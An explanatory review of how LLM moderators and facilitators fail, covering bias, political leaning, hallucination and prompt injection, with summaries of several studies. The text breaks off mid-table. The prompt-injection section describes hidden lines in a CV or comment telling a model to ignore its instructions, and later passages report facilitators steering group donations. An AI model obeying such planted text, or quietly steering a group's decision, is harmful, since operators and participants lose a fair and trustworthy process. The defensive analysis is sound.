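# Failure modes of LLM moderators and facilitators: bias, hallucination, prompt injection and political leaning

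## What LLM moderators and facilitators do, and where they can fail

A large language model (LLM) is a program that has learned, from a huge body of text, to predict how a piece of writing continues. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on LLMs. People who run forums, public consultations and meetings have begun using them to help manage discussions. An LLM moderator judges contributions, for example by flagging or removing posts. An LLM facilitator helps run the discussion by asking questions, summarising, or prompting people who haven't spoken. Korre, Tsirmpas and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction in *Evaluation and Facilitation of Online Discussions in the LLM Era*, and note that computer scientists mostly write about moderation while social scientists mostly write about facilitation.

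Research on these systems repeatedly finds four problems. Models treat some people or groups differently without good reason (bias). They favour one political side (political leaning). They produce content that has no basis in fact or in what participants wrote (hallucination). They also follow instructions that a participant has slipped into a contribution (prompt injection).

### The five jobs

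The most familiar job of an LLM moderator is judging posts. *Toward building deliberative digital media* reports that many deployments of Polis, a platform where people submit short comments and vote on each other's, have either a person or an AI system screen the comments. Korre and colleagues report that LLMs label politeness, disagreement and toxicity reliably but struggle with irony and humour. This is a problem for moderation because much online abuse is ironic and many posts that look abusive are jokes between friends.

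LLMs can also take on the more demanding job of leading a live discussion. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026), groups of three used a text chat to pick the best of three candidates for a professorship. Each member knew things about the candidates that the other two didn't, so a group could only identify the best one by sharing information. In some groups, a facilitator running on GPT-5 summarised the chat, nudged quiet members and argued against any agreement that formed too quickly. Of the groups with the facilitator, 52 of 92 (56.5%) agreed on the right candidate, compared with 15 of 46 (32.6%) without it, although the facilitator had no information about who the right candidate was. This suggests that LLM facilitators can help groups make better decisions, at least where a right answer exists. AI can help run spoken discussions too. The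 deliberative polls in *Understanding what citizens think about Antimicrobial Resistance* used an AI-assisted Stanford platform that ran video meetings of 8 to 10 people, managed the speaking queue and stepped in when someone was uncivil.

The third job is summarising many contributions. An agency with several thousand comments on a proposed rule can have a model group them and write an overview, work that once needed a team of readers. *Position: AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026) argues for this use because each extra participant costs so little. It also warns that minority viewpoints are often under-represented in both the models' training text and their summaries.

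A model can also use participants' opinions to write a consensus statement, a short text meant to express what the group can agree on. The Habermas Machine, described below, does this for groups of about five.

Finally, a model can answer factual questions inside a thread. On the social network X, a user can tag the chatbot Grok under a post and ask whether the post is true. Grok replies in the thread, where everyone following the argument can read the answer.

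### How the participants' words reach the model

An LLM does all five jobs in much the same way. The operator writes instructions. Software joins them to the participants' text and passes the result to the model as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). The model produces a likely next token, adds it to the sequence, and repeats this until the reply is complete.

The prompts that Córdova and colleagues published for their hiring experiment show how an LLM facilitator works in practice. Their software checked the chat every ten seconds. When it found a new message, it sent GPT-5 scoring rules and the transcript, which the prompt describes as "raw lines exactly as posted (newest last)". GPT-5 returned a score from 0 to 100 for each of three possible interventions: a summary, a nudge or a devil's advocate message. If the highest score was above 70, the software used a second prompt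 to have GPT-5 write that message in under 75 words. That prompt includes the facilitator's role, the hiring criteria and prohibitions such as "Do not fabricate attribute values".

An older system shows more clearly that the model is continuing a text. *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022) describes the predecessor of the Habermas Machine. The older system's prompt opened with a few sentences in the style of a citizens' jury report, followed by the question and the participants' opinions. The model was supposed to continue with a consensus statement. Sometimes it started with the label "Opinion:" instead, as if adding another participant's opinion, and the researchers had to remove the label before using the text for training. Current chat models have had much more training in following instructions and rarely make this mistake, but they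 still work by continuing a sequence.

### Where the four failures come from

Bias here means a systematic difference, not justified by the task, in how a model treats people, groups or options. It can arise because the model's predictions rest on associations in its training text. If that text mentions one religious group mostly in connection with violence, the model may rate a harmless post about that group as more threatening than the same post about another group, even without an instruction to do so.

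Political leaning is a consistent tendency for a model's output to favour one side of political disputes. It can come from the same associations, and also from later training, in which developers reward the answers that human raters prefer, so the raters' tastes shape the model's output. Enríquez and colleagues cite evidence that LLMs lean towards Western cultural values, which is roughly what one would expect given their training text.

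Hallucination is content that a model presents as fact, or as someone's view, although nothing in the world or in its input supports it. If a facilitator's summary lists a candidate as "good" at teaching, the sentence reads equally well whether or not anybody in the chat mentioned teaching. Producing a likely next word involves no separate step that checks the claim against the transcript. An operator can add such a step, or can write "do not fabricate" into the prompt as Córdova and colleagues did, but that instruction is only more text in the model's input, so it makes hallucination less likely without ruling it out.

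Prompt injection is text that a user or third party places in a model's input so that the model treats it as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post by David C (2025) for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses an LLM to score CVs. One applicant hides a line in their CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. In a consultation, a commenter could similarly end a comment by telling the model to present their view as the majority's. Databases once had a similar weakness, which programmers fixed by separating commands from data. David C argues that this fix isn't available for LLMs because the model doesn't distinguish between the two, and inside it there is "only ever 'next token'".

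Operators can put the participants' words between special markers or label them as untrusted. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls these useful engineering practices that do not create a hard security boundary. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) goes further and proves that perfect prevention is impossible in models that represent trusted and untrusted text in the same way and have no enforced separation between them. The proof has three parts:

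- The model cannot reliably recover where a piece of text came from.
- Untrusted text feeds into the same computation that determines what the model does.
- Training covers a finite number of examples, while the ways of rephrasing an instruction are endless.

The theorem is about *perfect* prevention. It does not establish how often attacks succeed against a well-defended system, which is the more practical question for someone running a forum.

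To limit the damage, David C advises that a model that reads a stranger's email should have no more powers than the stranger. This is sensible for an email assistant but fits a moderator badly, because a moderator's job is to read strangers' posts while holding power over them.

### The Habermas Machine

The standard example of consensus writing is the Habermas Machine, which a team mostly from Google DeepMind built. They named it after Jürgen Habermas, the theorist who proposed that rational people will come to agree if they deliberate under ideal conditions. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) tested it in experiments with 5,734 participants in the UK. A round on one question takes about 15 minutes and runs as follows.

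1. Each member of the group privately writes a paragraph of 10 to 200 words on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A first language model writes a batch of candidate group statements from these paragraphs.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the candidates. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings, and the machine shows the group the statements that come out on top.
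4. The members rank these statements themselves, and each writes a critique of the winner.
5. The machine writes revised statements using the opinions, the first winner and the critiques. The members rank again, then choose between the original winner and the revised one.

Step 3 is a simulated election. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) credit it as the part most responsible for statements that groups endorsed. The voting rule satisfies independence of clones, which means that several near-identical candidates can't split the vote and let a less popular one win. This matters because a model that writes 32 statements based on the same five opinions will write many that are almost the same.

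To compare the machine with people, the researchers recruited 75 groups of six and picked one member of each at random as mediator. They trained the mediators to write group statements and promised a bonus for each statement the group preferred. Participants then saw one statement from the mediator and one from the machine, and preferred the machine's 56% of the time. The difference was statistically clear but modest, and the mediators were amateurs. The comparison covers only first drafts, because the human mediators had no critique round. The machine's statements were longer (126 words on average against 105), but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers controlled for length.

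A panel of 155 outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but found no significant difference in whether the statements fairly summarized the opinions or included the minority view. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that people like what the machine writes, but much weaker evidence that it represents them better than an amateur would.

This kind of writing can come close to hallucination. *Habermas Machine*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong, describes a session on compulsory voting in which the winning statement proposed that the government invest in non-coercive ways to raise turnout, a compromise that none of the participants had brought up. They could read the statement, criticise it and vote it down, so it's fair to call the compromise a suggestion, but in a report to a minister on what the public thinks it would have been an invented opinion.

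The machine doesn't check facts, keep people on topic or moderate what they write. Tessler and colleagues say that ill-informed or harmful opinions may lead it to produce ill-informed or harmful statements. Participants can also submit dishonest opinions, and researchers have since used the experiment's data to test what one hostile participant can do.

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports the scholar Volpe's argument that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation, and that Habermas never wanted discussion organised around reaching consensus. Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can describe a settled disagreement, and that people may endorse it because they think the process was fair. The reply works for statements that do set out the disagreement. But the machine selects statements for predicted approval, so it may pass over the most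 accurate account of a dispute in favour of one that people like better.

### Counting a moderator's mistakes

Errors are easier to count when a model flags posts. Suppose 20 of 100 posts are harmful, and two moderators each flag 25 posts.

| | Moderator A | Moderator B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful posts flagged (of 20) | 15 | 5 |
| Harmless posts flagged (of 80) | 10 | 20 |
| Detection rate (flagged posts ÷ all posts) | 25 ÷ 100 = 25% | 25 ÷ 100 = 25% |
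| Precision (harmful flagged ÷ all flagged) | 15 ÷ 25 = 60% | 5 ÷ 25 = 20% |
| Recall (harmful flagged ÷ all harmful) | 15 ÷ 20 = 75% | 5 ÷ 20 = 25% |

The detection rate is the share of all posts that a model labels harmful, rightly or wrongly. It is the same for both moderators, even though B does no better than picking 25 posts at random. Precision is the share of flagged posts that are truly harmful. When it is low, innocent people lose their posts. Recall is the share of truly harmful posts that the moderator flags, and when it is low, abuse stays up. Flagging more posts usually raises recall but lowers precision, and flagging fewer usually does the reverse.

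These figures don't show bias unless they are broken down by group. If eight of moderator A's ten wrongly flagged posts came from supporters of one party, and that party's supporters wrote only half of the harmless posts, the overall precision would still be 60%. "Truly harmful" nearly always means that human labellers judged a post harmful. Korre and colleagues point out that people still disagree about which content should be removed, so part of any model's measured error reflects disagreement among humans.

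### Neutrality, and one model in many rooms

Human facilitators are expected to be neutral. In *It Is Not Only the Negative that Deserves Attention!*, Jundi, Vecchi and colleagues (2025) drew on the moderators' protocol of Regulation Room, a site where citizens discuss proposed government regulations. The properties they took from professional guidelines include expressing no opinion on the topic or the comment, using plain language, showing curiosity about the user's experience, and avoiding condescension. Designers also write neutrality into LLM prompts. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) began two prompts with "You are a neutral facilitator", and in one of them they also told the model not to take sides or add new arguments.

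LLMs can easily sound neutral. In a study by Jundi and colleagues, people rated replies from a LLaMA 3 model higher than those of professional moderators on neutrality and nearly every other measure. In direct comparisons, however, people slightly preferred the professionals' replies, and the researchers suspect that the high scores reflected the replies' form more than their content. A facilitator can also keep a polite, balanced tone while repeatedly bringing up one side's best point.

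A small lean of this kind in a human facilitator mostly affects one group. Suppose 1,000 groups each have their own human facilitator, and each facilitator shifts the group's decision by about 5 percentage points in a random direction. These shifts largely cancel, so the average shift is typically around 5 ÷ √1,000, or 0.16 points. If all 1,000 groups instead use the same model, with a constant lean of one point, the model does less harm in any one group than the typical human. But the average shift is a full point, about six times larger than with the human facilitators, and adding more groups does not reduce it.

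The arithmetic assumes that human facilitators err independently. If they all come from the same profession and share its politics, they will have a common lean too, though they will still vary in ways that copies of one model do not. Parisi and colleagues count the model's consistency as an advantage for their experiment, because a fixed facilitator removes the variation between facilitators. It could also help operators, since a lean that is the same everywhere is easier to measure and has to be corrected only once, provided somebody looks for it.

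## Bias in deciding what is hateful: six models given political personas

An accuracy score can miss a moderator's lean, because two moderators can make the same number of mistakes while one mostly deletes harmless posts and the other mostly leaves abuse up. In *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025) at the University of Queensland told six language models to judge hateful posts and memes from the point of view of people with strong political opinions. Accuracy hardly changed in most of the models, but what they flagged did, and on posts attacking political groups the changes followed the persona's politics.

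### How the personas got their politics

The researchers took 200,000 short descriptions of invented people from a public collection called PersonaHub, such as "A graduate student advocating for fair working conditions and organizing protests". Each model adopted the personas one at a time and answered the Political Compass Test, a 62-item questionnaire that scores answers on an economic scale from left to right and a social scale from libertarian to authoritarian. The researchers then picked 400 extreme personas per model, 100 from each corner of the grid formed by the two scales. For the political posts, they picked another 400 per model, half from the far economic left and half from the far economic right.

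Anyone can download and run the six models. Three handle only text: Llama-3.1 with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and Qwen2.5 with 32 billion. The other three also handle images. The text models judged 10,000 texts from a hate-speech dataset and 688 Reddit posts attacking political groups, and the image models judged 458 memes. Within each test, every persona judged the same items, so differences between personas can't come from the items.

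The prompt required the model's entire analysis to reflect the persona's "likely values, biases, worldview and sensitivity level to hateful content", so a model that followed this instruction well would be biased by design.

A persona's political label comes from the model's test answers, not from the persona's description. An "authoritarian-right persona" is therefore one under which this model gave authoritarian-right answers. This sometimes gives odd results. One of the researchers' examples of a libertarian-left persona is a sports fan who doesn't follow college basketball. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) shows that a model that answers "strongly disagree" to every statement on the test lands well inside the authoritarian half of the map.

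### Why accuracy hides the effect

Personas had little effect on accuracy, with one clear exception. Qwen2.5-32B classified 80.8% of the 10,000 texts correctly without a persona and averaged 81.3% with personas. Llama-3.1-70B went from 78.0% to 78.3%. The exception was Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small image model, which fell from 63.8% to 57.3% and, with personas, caught fewer than one in ten hateful memes.

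The detection rate, by contrast, varied with the persona. Llama-3.1-70B labelled 31.5% of the texts hateful under authoritarian-right personas and 36.7% under libertarian-left ones, a difference of 520 posts per 10,000. We can roughly estimate how many of those 520 posts were hateful from the precision and recall that Civelli and colleagues report. Their figures imply that about 2,180 of the 10,000 posts were hateful overall.

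| Llama-3.1-70B, per 10,000 texts | Authoritarian-right personas | Libertarian-left personas |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 3,150 | 3,670 |
| Hateful texts flagged (of about 2,180) | about 1,610 | about 1,820 |
| Harmless texts flagged (of about 7,820) | about 1,540 | about 1,850 |
| Precision | 51.1% | 49.5% |
| Recall | 73.8% | 83.5% |
| Accuracy | 78.9% | 77.9% |

Under the libertarian-left personas, the model caught about 210 more hateful texts and wrongly flagged about 310 more harmless ones. Accuracy fell by only one percentage point because the two changes nearly offset each other. On a real forum, catching more abuse wouldn't make up for removing more harmless posts, because the people spared abuse are mostly not the people whose posts are removed.

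Another reason accuracy is a poor guide here is that only about 22% of the texts were hateful. A moderator that never flagged anything would be right about 78% of the time, which is the score Llama-3.1-70B got without a persona.

The direction of the effect was fairly consistent, though less so than the researchers suggest. Libertarian-left personas flagged the most in five of the six models, but the order of the other three groups varied. With Qwen2.5-32B, for instance, the rate was 32.5% for libertarian-left personas and between 28.2% and 29.1% for the other three groups, with the authoritarian right slightly above the other two. This looks more like one unusually strict group than a steady increase from right to left.

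### Agreement, and hate aimed at the left and the right

In both the small and the large Llama, personas from the same political corner (such as two libertarian-left ones) agreed with each other slightly more than personas from different corners (such as a libertarian-left and an authoritarian-right one). If personas only added random noise, same-corner pairs would agree no more than the others. Civelli and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement (0 is chance level, 1 is perfect agreement). On the 10,000 texts, same-corner pairs averaged 0.836 in the small Llama, and different-corner pairs averaged 0.826. In the large Llama, the averages were 0.878 and 0.840.

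The gap grew from 0.16 standard deviations in the small Llama to 0.63 in the large one, with Qwen2.5-32B in between at 0.38. The researchers also report very low p-values, but these deserve little weight because each persona appears in hundreds of pairs, so the pairs aren't independent. The evidence that the gap grows with model size comes mainly from two Llama models, but *Navigating the digital spectrum* found a similar pattern in two other model families, where larger models moved further apart on the political test when given opposing personas. Larger models seem to be better at adopting a persona, including its prejudices.

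Agreement was much lower on the 688 political posts. For the large Llama model, kappa was 0.583 between personas on the same political side and 0.414 between personas on different sides. At least one persona disagreed with the rest on 96% of these posts, although a single dissenter among the 400 personas was enough for a post to count.

The researchers then used odds ratios to compare how often left and right personas flagged attacks on particular groups. The odds are the number of posts flagged divided by the number not flagged. The odds ratio is the left personas' odds divided by the right personas' odds, so a ratio above 1 means the left personas flagged a larger share. For attacks on liberals, the large Llama flagged 69.6% under left personas (odds of 2.29) and 51.0% under right personas (odds of 1.04), which gives a ratio of about 2.2.

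| Target of the post | Llama-70B, left personas | Llama-70B, right personas | Odds ratio, Llama-70B | Odds ratio, Qwen-32B | Odds ratio, Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 69.6% | 51.0% | 2.19 | 1.98 | 2.14 |
| Communists | 68.8% | 55.0% | 1.78 | 1.63 | 2.47 |
| Democrats | 64.9% | 49.0% | 1.93 | 1.24 | 1.71 |
| Left-wingers | 61.2% | 41.4% | 2.23 | 1.74 | 2.12 |
| Right-wingers | 63.1% | 75.9% | 0.54 | 0.78 | 1.76 |
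| Republicans | 55.5% | 68.0% | 0.59 | 0.78 | 1.54 |
| Conservatives | 53.9% | 61.6% | 0.73 | 0.74 | 1.77 |

In the small Llama, left personas were stricter about everything, including attacks on conservatives. In the two larger models, left and right personas were each stricter about attacks on their own side. This second pattern is more worrying, because an operator could correct a moderator that is too strict about everything by raising the threshold for removal, but no single threshold corrects one that protects one side more than the other.

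Left and right personas can be compared within a row because they judged the same posts, but comparing rows with each other isn't fair, since the posts about liberals may be nastier than the posts about conservatives. Human labellers had marked all 688 posts as hateful, so the figures show how much political hate each kind of persona missed, but not how often a left persona would take down ordinary criticism of Democrats, or a right persona ordinary criticism of Republicans. On a political forum, wrongly removing such criticism may matter more than missing hate.

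### The limits of an assigned persona

The University of Queensland's *How AI bias can creep into online content moderation* (2026) quotes Gianluca Demartini, who led the team, as saying that the work shows an underlying risk that LLMs will lean towards certain perspectives when they identify hateful comments. The experiment supports a narrower claim, because the researchers assigned the models extreme personas and told them to reproduce those personas' biases. It measures how much a prompt can bias a moderator, but not how biased a moderator is without such a prompt. The comparison of political targets also includes no results for a model without a persona.

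Nonpolitical personas can also change how models label hate speech. *Hateful Person or Hateful Model?* (2025) gave four models personas based on Myers-Briggs personality types, and their labels shifted.

The narrower claim still matters in practice because whoever writes a moderator's prompt can make the moderator partisan, by accident or on purpose, and a check of overall accuracy would probably miss it. A prompt that asks the model to judge posts "as a typical member of this community would" also gives it a persona. That persona would presumably have a weaker effect than the extreme ones in the experiment, but it may still have some.

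### Bias without a persona

Without any persona, the largest differences are between models. Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, gave seven systems the same 1.3 million artificial sentences. They built the 958,500 hateful ones by inserting 125 group names into the same set of phrases, so the wording was identical for every group. The systems included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the moderation services of OpenAI and Mistral, and each returned a score from 0 to 1. For hateful sentences about "woke people", the average score ranged from 0.417 on OpenAI's service to 0.943 on Mistral's. For Christians, it ranged from 0.588 to 0.970.

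Some of this is a difference in scale. Mistral's service seems to flag anything above 0.629 and OpenAI's anything above 0.40, so the same score can lead to different decisions. But the systems also disagree about sentences that praise a group. Mistral's service gave friendly sentences about alt-right members an average of 0.957, far above its threshold, while GPT-4o gave them 0.000, so whether such a post stays up depends on which company's system the forum uses.

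A political lean is harder to infer from these numbers. A score for "woke people" means little without the matching score for an opposing group. Averaged over the seven systems, hateful sentences about ideological groups scored 0.557 and those about race 0.786, but the gap need not reflect bias, because many definitions of hate speech, including the one Fasching and Lelkes use, cover race and gender but not political opinion. The tested models are also about two generations old.

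Smaller models can differ even more. *Safety-Flag* (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B wrongly flagged 85% of harmless content and missed 8% of harmful content, while OLMo-2-7B wrongly flagged 10% and missed 54%. The Queensland team also used Llama-3.1-8B, and by their figures it wrongly flagged only about 18% to 20% of harmless texts. The two studies used different texts and instructions, so an operator can't look up one fixed error rate for a model.

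The best recent evidence comes from *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026), which filled 421 sentence templates, 325 of them hateful, with each of seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. Hy4 Preview, one of the four models tested, missed 30 of the 325 hateful sentences when the target was women, but an average of about three for each of the other six groups, a gap of 8.3 percentage points. DeepSeek Flash also missed more hateful sentences about women, with a gap of 4.4 points.

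The models also gave reasons for their verdicts. Hy4 called "I really can't stand women like you" a personal dislike of one individual, but called the same sentence about trans people an attack on a group. Its reasons contrasted in this way in 22 of its 30 misses. A model's stated reason may not be what produced its answer, so this is only a clue to the cause.

The two sentences arguably don't mean quite the same thing. "Woman" is an ordinary way to refer to a person, whereas a speaker who mentions that someone is trans is usually making a point of it. That might excuse some of the misses on "women like you", but Hy4 also let through "Women are just so sickening", which this difference doesn't excuse.

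Models can also treat people differently because of their dialect. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reviews research from 2019 onwards in which classifiers were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English offensive as other tweets. Some of this bias comes from the human labels used in training. In one of the reviewed studies, labellers with more racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, found that a widely used toxicity model scored African American English 1.8 times as toxic on average as standard English.

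Those are older classifiers, not LLMs, and direct evidence on LLM moderators is thinner. *Who Speaks Matters* (2024) found that adding signs of the speaker's ethnicity, including dialect, flipped some hate-speech verdicts in four LLMs. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) found that language models link tweets in African American English to more negative stereotypes than tweets with the same meaning in standard English, and that the effect is stronger when the two are presented together. The study tested stereotypes, not moderation, but a model with these associations would still have them when moderating posts.

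Reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves with pride or affection, are even harder to judge. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested nine systems on 300 posts labelled by people from the affected communities. Agreement with those labels was close to chance, and mostly slightly below chance for the slur reclaimed in Black communities. Answering "reclaimed" every time would have been right for about 59% of the posts. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation model did better than that, and only with definitions added to the prompt. The same definitions made two other models worse. These models are also older, and newer ones may do better.

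Models also detect hate speech less well in some languages than in others. In *SEAHateCheck* (2026), a test in Southeast Asian languages, most models did well in Vietnamese and Indonesian, but several open models did poorly in Tamil and Tagalog. *Is AI Ready for Multimodal Hate Speech Detection?* (2026) reports that even Gemini-3 missed far more hateful posts when they were in Chinese. A multilingual forum could end up with strict moderation in one language and hardly any in another, under the same written rules.

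A moderator should change its verdict when the rule changes. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (Zhang, Peng and Loftin, 2026) tested four models on the same posts under three separate rules, covering offensive wording, harmful intent, and usable instructions for causing harm. On a set of public comments, GPT-5.2 caught 94% of the posts that broke the wording rule, but its accuracy was only 63%. The models tended to flag mild, joking or quoted language under this rule. Under the intent rule, GPT-5.2 was 91% accurate but caught only a third of the posts that broke it, so accuracy is misleading here, as it was in the persona experiment.

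The study's reference labels are weaker than human ones. Another model, GPT-4.1, scored the posts, and a formula turned its scores into verdicts. For the intent rule, those verdicts matched existing human labels 75% of the time on the dataset the researchers checked, so some of GPT-5.2's apparent misses may be errors in the labels.

### Evidence in the models' favour

Some apparent model errors are human errors. Grossman, Mensah and Stamos interviewed 16 students from a Stanford course in which groups built moderation bots, many of which ran on LLMs. The students mostly found the models more accurate than expected. When a model's label differed from a student's, a closer look often persuaded the student that the model's label had merit.

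That is encouraging, but the evidence is weak. The interviews don't show how often the model turned out to be right, the 16 volunteers came from a class of 161, and a student who rereads a post after seeing the model's answer isn't judging it independently. The students also complained, mainly that small changes in a prompt's wording could change the results. One group's bot for detecting investment scams had a precision of 90% but a recall of only 58%.

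Wang and Song's results are more encouraging than their headline finding suggests. All four models scored above 95% on balanced accuracy, the average of the share of hateful posts caught and the share of harmless posts left alone. A moderator that never flags anything scores only 50% on this measure, though it can score much higher on plain accuracy if most posts are harmless. Most combinations of model and group showed no clear gap in missed hate. MiniMax M3.1 Flash changed its verdict depending on the group named in under 1% of the hateful templates, compared with 10.5% for Hy4. Large gaps between groups are evidently avoidable, at least on simple sentences in English.

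### Testing a moderator with matched posts

An operator can look for these gaps without access to the model's internals. Like Wang and Song, they can write posts that differ only in the group mentioned, run them through the moderator, and compare the errors. The test needs hateful posts, to find out which groups the moderator leaves exposed to abuse, and harmless ones, to find out which groups it wrongly removes posts about. It should use the same prompt and model as the forum, since either can shift the results.

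Suppose an operator writes 300 hateful sentences, each in two versions, one about liberals and one about conservatives. The moderator misses 12 of the versions about liberals (4%) and 24 of those about conservatives (8%). The excess miss rate for conservatives is 8 − 4 = 4 percentage points. With more than two groups, the operator subtracts the average miss rate of the other groups from each group's rate.

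To see whether this could be luck, the operator looks only at the sentences where the two versions got different verdicts. If the moderator missed six sentences in both versions, that leaves 18 it missed only for conservatives and six it missed only for liberals. If it had no lean, each of these 24 would be equally likely to be missed for either group, and a split at least as lopsided as 18 to 6 would come up only about 2% of the time. The operator then repeats the test with harmless sentences, such as mild criticism of each party's tax policy, a step missing from the Queensland experiment.

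Comparing error rates on ordinary, unmatched posts can mislead. In Wang and Song's data, one model wrongly flagged 10.4% of the harmless sentences about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. On matched sentences, the gap shrank to 3.6 points. Most of the wrong flags had come from reclaimed slurs, which the test set included for only some groups. These errors are still a problem for the people whose posts are removed, but they need a different fix, because the model was misreading reclaimed slurs rather than reacting to the mention of a group.

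Matching is limited because template sentences are simpler than real posts and some insults for one side have no equivalent for the other. Speakers of the dialect need to write the dialect pairs, or the test may only measure how the model reacts to a bad imitation.

Wang and Song tried to close the gap by adding a definition of hate speech that lists sex as a protected characteristic. Hy4's excess miss rate for women fell from 8.3 to 6.7 points, a change small enough to be chance. The definition didn't mention immigrants, and the excess for them rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points. Some of Hy4's explanations mentioned that immigrants weren't on the list. An operator who edits the prompt to help one group therefore needs to rerun the test for all of them.

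## Bias in leading a live discussion: the charity allocation experiment

A facilitator's bias may not show in any single message, so researchers have to look for it in what groups decide. In an experiment where small groups decided how to donate real money, Parisi and colleagues at Google DeepMind found signs of steering, which is a facilitator's influence on what a group decides, as distinct from how much its members agree.

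### The task

The experiment ran in November 2025 with 879 participants from the recruitment site Prolific, in groups of three. In each of three rounds, every member privately divided a budget among three of nine charities. The group then chatted by text for five minutes under animal names, and each member privately divided the budget again. The average of the three final divisions counted as the group's decision. The researchers donated $7,200 in line with these decisions and gave more weight to groups whose members agreed closely. Participants knew this, so they had a reason to agree.

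Each group had a different kind of facilitation in each round, in random order. Study 1 (204 people) compared Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 mini, all with the same one-sentence prompt to help the group agree on an exact split. Study 2 (675 people) used only Gemini 2.5 Flash and compared two facilitation strategies against having no facilitator. The summarising facilitator recapped people's views, pointed out tensions and suggested next steps. The principles facilitator looked for six problems, such as one person dominating or the group agreeing before anyone had given a reason, and responded with a short question or nudge. Both prompts instructed the model not to introduce its own ideas.

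### How the researchers scored consensus

The main outcome was the change in a consensus score between the first and the final private divisions. The score is based on Krippendorff's alpha, a standard measure of agreement that compares two averages:

- **Disagreement:** the average squared difference between members' figures for the same charity.
- **Overall spread:** the average squared difference between any two of the nine figures in the round, whichever charities they belong to.

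Alpha is 1 minus the ratio of disagreement to spread. The researchers converted it to a 0–100 scale, where 100 is perfect agreement, with the formula (300 × alpha + 100) ÷ 4 and counted anything below 0 as 0. If three members divide the budget 50/30/20, 40/40/20 and 60/20/20, the disagreement is 133 and the spread is 450, so alpha is 0.70 and the score is 78.

The formula gives odd results when a group wants to treat all three charities about equally. Members who propose 34/33/33, 33/34/33 and 33/33/34 differ by a single point, but they score 0 because the spread is tiny too. A few groups like this would add noise to the averages and make a real gain harder to detect. Parisi and colleagues also report simpler measures, such as the distance between members' allocations, and these don't show a clear gain from facilitation either.

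### What changed and what didn't

| Study 2, averages per round | No facilitator | Summarising | Principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus score before the chat | 88.7 | 87.6 | 87.9 |
| Rise in consensus score | 7.1 | 8.5 | 7.1 |
| Share for the Global Fund for Women, compared with no facilitator | – | −3.8 points | −5.5 points |
| Turns taken by the three humans | 15.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| Words written by the facilitator | 0 | 186 | 120 |
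| Inequality in turns (variance within the group) | 2.22 | 2.39 | 2.14 |
| "I felt heard and understood" (1–5) | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.4 |

Neither strategy raised consensus significantly more than an unfacilitated chat did. Consensus had little room to rise, because members' private allocations already scored about 88 before the chat, and the median score after an unfacilitated chat was 100. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether a facilitator helps people who start out far apart.

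The hiring experiment by Córdova and colleagues left more room for improvement, and facilitation did increase agreement there. The odds of a unanimous vote were more than four times as high with a facilitator as without one. The study counted a group as correct only if all three members voted for the best candidate, so some of its headline gain in correct decisions may have come from groups agreeing more often rather than from better judgment.

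The facilitators in the charity experiment did little to build consensus, but participants clearly preferred having one. They praised the summarising facilitator mostly for giving the chat structure and the principles facilitator for asking useful questions. People who preferred no facilitator mostly said their group already agreed.

The facilitators also seemed to affect where the money went. The Global Fund for Women, which funds women-led organisations, received 5.5 percentage points less under the principles facilitator than in unfacilitated rounds, and 3.8 points less under the summarising facilitator. In Study 1, groups facilitated by Gemini gave more to the International Fund for Animal Welfare than unfacilitated groups did, though this comparison presumably uses people from Study 2, because Study 1 had no unfacilitated rounds.

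These shifts do not fit an evident political leaning. A progressive bias would be unlikely to reduce funding for women's rights, and there is no obvious reason why a conservative bias would increase funding for animal welfare.

If every group carried equal weight, the shift cost the Global Fund for Women about $65 of the $6,281 that Study 2 paid out, and the charity still received the fourth-largest of the nine donations. But a 5.5-point shift in a city's $10 million grants budget would redirect $550,000.

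### How a summary can move a decision

Parisi and colleagues suggest a mechanism based on their reading of the transcripts, in which facilitators often restated the splits that participants had proposed. Repeating an unusual proposal can turn it into an anchor, a number that people adjust from even if they would otherwise have ignored it. The repetition may also make the proposal look more legitimate.

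An invented example shows how this could work. Three people divide a budget between a women's charity, an ocean charity and a rainforest charity.

| Illustrative figures | Women | Ocean | Rainforest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's first choice | 40 | 30 | 30 |
| Ben's first choice | 40 | 30 | 30 |
| Cal's first choice | 10 | 60 | 30 |
| Everyone's final choice, no facilitator | 40 | 30 | 30 |
| Everyone's final choice, with facilitator | 25 | 45 | 30 |

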